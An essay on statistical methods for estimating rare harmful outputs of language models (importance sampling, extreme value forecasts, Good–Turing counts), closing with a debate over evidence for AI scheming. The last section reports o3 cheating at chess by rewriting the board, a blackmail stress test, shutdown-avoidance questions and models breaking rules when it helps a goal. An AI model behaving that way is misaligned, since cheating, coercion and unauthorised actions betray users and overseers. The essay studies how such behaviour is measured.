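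Angell and colleagues made their unsafe models by steering. They recorded a model's internal numbers on safe and unsafe examples, took the difference between the two averages, and added it back while the model was writing. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. However, they checked it against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm a rate of one in a million.

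They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for another.

The method can give badly wrong estimates if the unsafe model fails differently from the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the original model gives two harmful answers, A and B, each once in 20,000 runs. The unsafe model gives A half the time but B only once in a million runs. In 500 runs, researchers will almost certainly see only A, and they will estimate a rate of 0.005%, half the true one. If B turns up once, its weight is 0.00005 / 0.000001 = 50, and the estimate jumps to 10%. The average over endless repetitions would be right, but nearly every single estimate would be too low, and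 the researchers couldn't tell from the data.

Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the unsafe model with the original one, but they can still miss a kind of harm that neither model produces in the sample.

A related method gradually mixes in a second model that misbehaves more, measures the failure rate where failures are common, and extrapolates back to the original model. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* reports that this worked for the small model Qwen 3 4B with a thirtieth of the usual runs. A reader objected that the two models may prefer different insults. If the original would say "buffoon" and the other says "numbskull", mixing in more of the second model raises only the rate of "numbskull", so the extrapolation misses the "buffoons", which is the same weakness as under-coverage. The paper also acknowledges that the straight-line relation it extrapolates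 is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

Importance sampling also requires the original model's probability for each answer, which outsiders often can't get for a commercial model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses models that outsiders can only query.

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a different source of randomness. Their models always chose the most likely next token, so only the input varied. They wanted the probability that a random input would produce one particular token, and importance sampling worked best among the methods they compared. This method draws more of the inputs likely to produce the token, then corrects for the oversampling. The correction requires the true probability of each input. Wu and Hilton knew this because they had defined the inputs by a formula, but nobody has such a formula for what people will ask a chatbot.

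### Forecasting the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed mostly at Anthropic, that uses a test on a few hundred queries to predict how a model will do on many thousands.

The first step is to measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is much more informative than a single run, in which two queries could both get a refusal even if one has a failure rate of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100 million.

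Next they look only at the ten queries with the highest probabilities, the top 1% in a test of 1,000, since a few queries often account for most of the risk. They want to know how high the probability will be for the top 0.001%, which a developer would expect to meet once in 100,000 queries.

To answer it, they use a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one query in *n* reaches, then for large *n*

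−log Q(n) ≈ c × n⁻ᵏ

where *c* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten highest values. In practice they transform each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and the pattern becomes a straight line when they plot the scores against log *n*. They fit a line and extend it.

An invented example shows what this implies. The pattern means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log *Q* by the same factor, here a half:

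| One query in | Has a failure rate of at least | −log₁₀ of the rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 8 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But according to the forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that fails about 10% of the time.

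From these forecasts, Jones and colleagues calculate three kinds of risk. One is the highest probability among all the queries. Another is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. The last is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even when each query is unlikely to fail. If a million queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, at least one failure is practically certain.

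### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from small subsets of these queries and compared them with the results for much larger subsets.

Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all settings, including tests of only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries instead of the top ten. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

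The forecasts that missed may have missed by a lot. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors probably concern tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. But such errors matter to a developer who needs to know whether a failure will occur once or a thousand times in a billion uses.

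In most of the experiments, the "failure" was also one exact sentence. Researchers can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers, so even a rate of 1 in 100 million is easy to measure. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the keyword's highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and correctly predicted whether it would pass 50% three times out of four. This is encouraging because a keyword search is more realistic than looking for one exact sentence, though a keyword can also appear in a harmless answer.

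They also tested a case without hostile users, in which Claude wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as a sales or health assistant, and a model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A model's choice between two written options may not predict what it would do as an agent in a long task.

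The larger assumption is that future queries will be of the same kind as the test queries. This may not hold, because attackers change their approach when one fails and users find new uses for a model. The ten highest values also can't reveal a danger that is absent from the sample. If one query in a million contains a glitch token that causes a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly include none, and the line fitted to the top ten values will not account for it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They hope to extend the forecasts to billions of queries, but nobody can check such a forecast before release.

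### Estimating what nobody has seen

All these methods start with a failure someone has already described. A developer may also want to know how many failures will be of a kind nobody has described yet.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate this while working on wartime codes. Suppose a developer collects a random sample of *N* failures and sorts them into kinds, and *N*₁ of the kinds appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

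P(new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

If the developer has 200 failures and 30 kinds appear only once, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%. This is because 30 of the failures have no match among the other 199, so each of them would have been the first of its kind if it had come last.

The 15% is a share of the failures, so if 2% of all uses end in failure, about 0.3% of uses will fail in a way the developer hasn't seen. The estimate doesn't show how harmful these unseen failures are, or whether they belong to a few dozen kinds or many thousands.

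The result depends on how finely the developer sorts the failures. A developer who separates "wrong date" from "wrong year" will have more kinds of failure that appear once than one who combines them. The failures must also be a random sample of those that occur in use, so it would be a mistake to apply the formula to a catalogue such as *WeirdChat*, which looked for particular behaviours and merged similar prompts.

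Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, propose a rule for how the number of known kinds grows as a developer collects more failures within one fixed use, such as reviewing contracts:

kinds found ≤ A + σ ln(failures examined)

If the number of kinds stays close to this limit and σ is 1.85, their cautious value, finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many failures. A developer who has found 17 kinds in 7,000 failures would then need more than 100,000 failures to reach 22.

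But this growth is an assumption. Arbuzov and colleagues chose σ from published lists that sort roughly 10,000 to 300,000 errors into 8 to 20 categories. Each list gives only the final number of categories, which also depends on what its makers found convenient. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption still needs to be tested by taking samples of different sizes from one use and counting the kinds of failure in each. They also mention another common pattern, where the number of kinds grows roughly with the square root of the number of failures. Under that pattern, going from 17 kinds to 22 would take only about 1.7 times as many failures.

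The Good–Turing estimate is a quick way to tell the two patterns apart. If the number of kinds grows logarithmically, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is σ/*N*, so a sample of any size should contain about σ (roughly two) kinds that appear only once. Under the square-root pattern, about half of all kinds should appear only once. The developer who found 30 kinds that appear only once among 200 failures would have good reason to doubt the logarithmic pattern.

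### Which rare faults are worth correcting

Fixing a rare failure may not help much. In 1984 Adams, a researcher at IBM, studied the faults customers had encountered in the company's software. Most were so rare that correcting them one by one gained little. Most of the benefit came from removing a few frequent faults, which tended to show up early. A correction could also introduce a new fault. Adams concluded that once a program had been in use for long enough, a typical customer was better off installing most corrections only after running into the problems they fixed.

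Suppose a model has ten common flaws that each cause one failure in 10,000 uses, and 1,000 rare flaws that each cause one in 100 million. Fixing a common flaw removes about 10% of all failures, while fixing a rare one removes 0.001%. If each fix has a 1-in-1,000 chance of creating a new common flaw, fixing a rare flaw adds, on average, ten times as many failures as it removes.

This calculation treats all failures as equally bad, which is reasonable for a program that prints a wrong page number but not for a chatbot that encourages suicide. Waiting until a user runs into the problem is also a poor policy when the first failure can kill someone. And if there were far more rare flaws, say a million, together they would cause ten times as many failures as the common ones, even though fixing any one of them would still prevent almost none.

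In that situation, developers need a correction that removes many rare failures at once, so an explanation of one failure is most valuable when it identifies a cause that many failures share. Individual glitch tokens rarely come up in conversation, and repairing just one is hardly worth the effort. But barely trained embeddings cause thousands of such failures, and a developer can remove most of them by training the tokenizer and the model on the same text.

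### The dispute over anecdotes about scheming

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give a striking example when nobody knows how often such behaviour occurs. In their paper comparing AI research with the ape-language studies, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that many claims about AI *scheming* ("covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals") rest on anecdotes. Much of the work appears in blog posts and social media threads, and as far as they could see, none of the main papers claiming evidence of scheming had passed formal peer review when they wrote in 2025.

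Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish examples also report how often the behaviour occurred, under what circumstances, and a comparison that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although it might simply have played badly.

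They expect the objection that an anecdote is enough for someone worried about the worst case, and they answer it with an example from tennis. If a player calls an opponent's serve out when it was in, no one can tell from that call alone whether the player cheated or made a mistake. Counting wrong calls would help, particularly if someone also counted the serves that the player wrongly called in. An honest player with poor eyesight should make both kinds of wrong call, while a cheat will mostly make the kind that helps them win.

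One researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies agreed with much of this in an online reply, but argued that the evidence needed depends on the aim. A claim that a model tends to deceive people needs rates and control conditions, because it is easy to get almost any behaviour by asking for it. A claim that a model is *able* to do something can rest on one example, provided the behaviour is too sophisticated to be luck. In red-teaming, where testers try to break a model's safety training, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the model always follows its rules. The researcher also denied that the blackmail study had hidden how contrived its scenario was, saying that the study had prominently presented it as a stress test.

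The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that a single example proves something can happen, but not that it tends to happen. The reply is right that red-teamers don't need a failure rate to report a broken rule. But readers usually want to know whether the behaviour will occur in ordinary use, and the objection is right that anecdotes can't establish that.

Adding a percentage doesn't fully answer the objection either. If a model blackmails someone in 80% of runs of one invented scenario, 80% is the failure rate for that scenario. Researchers would still need to know how often similar situations arise, just as *WeirdChat* would need data on how often people ask about lifeboats.

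Summerfield and colleagues also argue that researchers shouldn't accept weaker evidence of scheming just because scheming could be catastrophic, since lower standards invite bias. They are right about what researchers should believe, but a company can take precautions against scheming even if it thinks scheming is unlikely.

Some later work at the same institute tries to learn about models' tendencies without estimating how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues change 12 features of a model's situation and estimate how much each one affects its unauthorised behaviour. Järviniemi had co-written one of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticised. The new study takes explicit steps to avoid circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to confirm it. *Methodology for inferring propensities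 of LLMs*, a post by a member of the team, distinguishes this work from red-teaming because its aim is to test theories about why models might become misaligned. If a theory predicts that a model will break rules more often when doing so helps it reach a goal, researchers can vary only whether it helps and compare the rates. The comparison can support or weaken the theory even if the situation is too artificial to show how often the model would break rules in ordinary use.
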